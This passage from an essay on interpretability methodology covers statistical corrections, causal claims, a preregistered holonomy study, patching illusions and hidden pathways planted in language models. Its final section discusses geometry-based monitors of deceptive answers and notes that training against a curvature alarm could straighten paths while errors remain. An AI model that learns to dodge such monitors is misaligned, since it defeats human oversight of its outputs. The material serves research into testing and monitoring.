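Results can change for reasons as mundane as a change of hardware. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and seed on a different GPU, and some AUROC values changed by up to 0.21. They therefore report only averages over many configurations.

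Correction for multiple tests is especially important for geometric measures because researchers can choose among many layers and formulas. Four measures at 28 layers on five sets of prompts give 560 tests. If none of the effects were real, about 28 of them would still have p-values below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem in a BERT model with random weights, where several principal components of the activations appeared to correlate with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Other effects are harder to dismiss because they are large compared with chance, even though they are no larger than in a random network.

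Comparing a trained network with B random ones gives a p-value of at least 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for one planned test at the 5 per cent level. The simplest correction for 560 tests divides that level by 560, which would require more than 11,000 random networks. Far fewer are needed if all the measures are put on a common scale and only the largest result from each network is compared. If the trained network's largest result exceeds those of all 20 random networks, the p-value for the whole search is 1/21, or 0.048.

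Even good evidence may fit more than one mechanism. In statistics, evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out every other explanation that the stated assumptions allow. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions. Two human coders saw the same general pattern in a sample of 30, although some counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. In King and colleagues' experiment with pushes along the recent path, for example, the assumption to test is that a push affects entropy only through the bend.

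*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to describe the gap between evidence and claim. The lowest rung is association, for example that high curvature accompanies refusals. The next is intervention, for example that changing the activations makes refusals more common on average. The highest is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different.

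Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this partly to unsettled terminology, since readers can take verbs such as "encodes" to mean either a correlation or a cause.

### A preregistered study of holonomy

Holonomy is the amount by which a frame, a small set of reference arrows, has rotated after moving round a closed loop without being deliberately turned. On a flat sheet, the frame returns unrotated. On a globe, an arrow that travels from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole returns at 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, to its original direction. If the globe's radius is 1, the loop encloses an area of π/2, so the rotation per unit of area is 1. This is the curvature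 of the globe's surface, which is different from the path curvature κ.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested whether holonomy is higher along directions that carry meaning for the current text. Richards preregistered the study, fixing the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for judging the result before looking at the measurements.

Richards recorded the last token's activation after block 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 390 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. He used a sparse autoencoder to choose three kinds of plane for each activation. An active plane contained the directions of the strongest usable pair of active dictionary entries. A mixed plane combined an active entry with a randomly chosen inactive one, and a random plane used two random directions. He measured each plane at two magnitudes, for a total of 2,340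 measurements.

The magnitude is the length of the activation's component within the plane. It tends to be larger in active planes than in mixed ones, and could affect holonomy by itself. Richards therefore moved the centre of each loop until this component had one of two fixed lengths. The random planes started with much smaller magnitudes, so he made no matched comparison with them. He therefore left his prediction about the order of all three types undecided, as the plan required.

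He measured lengths and angles by their effect on the next layer's output. To check the method, he varied the radius of a few loops. Rotation should grow with the square of the radius, because a loop twice as wide encloses four times the area. The fitted exponent was 2.03.

Active planes had about 25 per cent less holonomy than mixed ones, the opposite of what Richards had predicted. The difference in log holonomy was −0.294, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.440 to −0.149, or reductions of 36 to 14 per cent. If he had not stated his prediction beforehand, he could easily have presented this result as evidence that meaningful directions are smoother.

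Richards had decided to count only a change of at least 25 per cent, or 0.223 on the log scale, as material. He called a prediction falsified if the whole interval lay below +0.223, so a prediction could be falsified even if the effect was exactly zero. Here the interval excludes zero, so the data support a difference in the opposite direction. But the interval includes reductions smaller than the corresponding threshold of −0.223, so only the point estimate supports the claim that the reduction is material.

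Richards does not conclude that meaning reduces holonomy. Both directions in an active plane are in use, and they are the strongest usable pair, while a mixed plane has only one direction in use. The difference in holonomy could therefore come from either the strength of the entries or the number of active ones. He also did not measure whether holonomy affects the model's output, and he makes no claim that it does.

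Moving the loops may also centre them on activations that the model would not naturally produce. The median shift was 10.6 loop radii for active planes and 13.9 for mixed ones, or about 6 and 8 per cent of the activation's length. Differences in this shift explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the holonomy gap, which is evidence against a simple linear effect of the shift on the gap.

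Distortion of the frame is a more serious possibility. The frame can stretch and shear as well as rotate as it moves round the loop, and differences in total distortion explained 40 per cent of the variation in the gap. If total distortion includes rotation, as the name "transport residual norm" suggests, some of this relation is automatic. Distortion excluding rotation explained 14 per cent of the variation, and the more robust of its confidence intervals included zero.

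As a next step, Richards proposes comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair, and matching the planes for distortion. The existing study has a clearly defined measure and one main planned test, which is rare in studies of activation geometry. However, it covers only one layer of one model and doesn't connect holonomy with any behaviour.

### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that ordinary text never activates. Many interventions use activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods moved activations away from those the model naturally produces (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

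Combining coordinates from different natural activations can produce a point outside the region where natural activations lie. For example, if they all lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can switch on an otherwise unused unit. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, one unit adds the first two entries of its input, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit outputs zero for all natural inputs of classes A and B. One class B input is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the two gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now outputs A, as predicted, but only because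 of a unit that plays no part in its outputs for natural inputs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of three units, with weights 0, 2 and 1. In one run the units have the values (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. In another they have the values (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Only the third unit affects the difference, since the first has a weight of 0 and the second is always zero.

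Suppose we copy only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first. The values become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The patch reproduces the second run's output without changing the third unit. To detect the illusion, the study recommends removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. Here this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect.

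Liu and Chen tested whether researchers can detect such cases in real language models. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could disable them to see which interventions depended on them.

The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural ones was a poor indicator of whether the patch had worked by the proper route. For prompts about the gender of a pronoun, it identified patches that succeeded by the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. These activations were often closer to natural ones than those that worked by the proper route. Keeping a push small, as in King and colleagues' experiment, therefore doesn't ensure that it works by the proper route.

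A better test is to rerun each intervention while keeping MLP neurons later in the network within the range they had in natural runs with the same answer, as Liu and Chen did. If much of the effect disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was often much lower when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

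In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen trained a method to find an effective direction but excluded the most obvious ones, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on unnatural activity. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring only about out-of-range neurons, because the same criterion detected at most 2.6 per cent of cases in which a planted pathway stayed within the normal ranges.

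Training an intervention to have a large effect creates a further problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to copy. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. For example, in a small Qwen model reading a film review, copying one learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input.

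For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation changes the output by 2 and one part changes it by 6, the rest must change it by −4. The learned part has the larger effect because it leaves out the part that has the opposite effect, but this doesn't make it a purer representation of the concept. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one, most of the excess disappeared. Researchers who search for the bend with the greatest effect on entropy would need a similar comparison.

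### What would have to read a bend

If a model uses the bend in a token path, some part of it must first compute the steps. An attention head could do this by attending to the previous token and subtracting that token's vector from the current one, which would turn x₃ into x₃ − x₂. A later head could fetch the previous step, and an MLP block could compare the two steps.

In GPT-2 XL, each head works with only 64 numbers per token, while the residual stream has 1,600. A single head could therefore compute the step only within a small subspace. If the model detects curvature this way, curvature over the whole residual stream is probably the wrong variable to measure, and researchers should look for the subspace the heads use.

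This account predicts that disabling a later-layer head that reads the bend would leave the earlier path's curvature unchanged but reduce the effect on entropy of pushes that alter the bend. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that other parts of a network can compensate when researchers remove one. Joshi and colleagues point out that a positive result can show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only one.

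### Monitoring without a mechanism

Someone who only wants a warning of wrong answers may not need mechanistic evidence. A geometric score that reliably flagged answers for a person to check could be useful even if that person didn't know how it worked. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks instead of by how well they explain the model.

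They object that success on one task may not carry over to new conditions. They cite probes that became unreliable when the data changed, and argue that knowing why a method works helps predict when it will fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more favorable to the practical view, but points out that a test of usefulness still needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty.

These objections support a lower, though still demanding, standard for monitoring than for mechanistic claims. The developer can skip the intervention and the search for components, but has to fix the score and its alarm threshold before the final test. That test should use new texts of the kind the monitor will be used on, and the score should outperform simpler measures such as answer length and token probabilities. Confounds matter less here than in a study of mechanism, because a score that tracks length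 can still find errors. But if length alone works as well, there is no reason to compute the geometry, and either monitor may fail when users start asking for shorter answers.

The test also has to reflect how rare the problem is. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest ones. If the scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the monitor's AUROC would be about 0.96. Out of 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one alarm in 63 would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a quick second check, but not if it blocks the answer.

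Each new version of the model needs a new test, because training can change the geometry without a matching change in performance. When King and colleagues penalised curvature during training, paths became straighter while the models' prediction loss stayed about the same. A developer who trained a model to avoid triggering a curvature-based alarm might therefore get straighter paths and just as many wrong answers.
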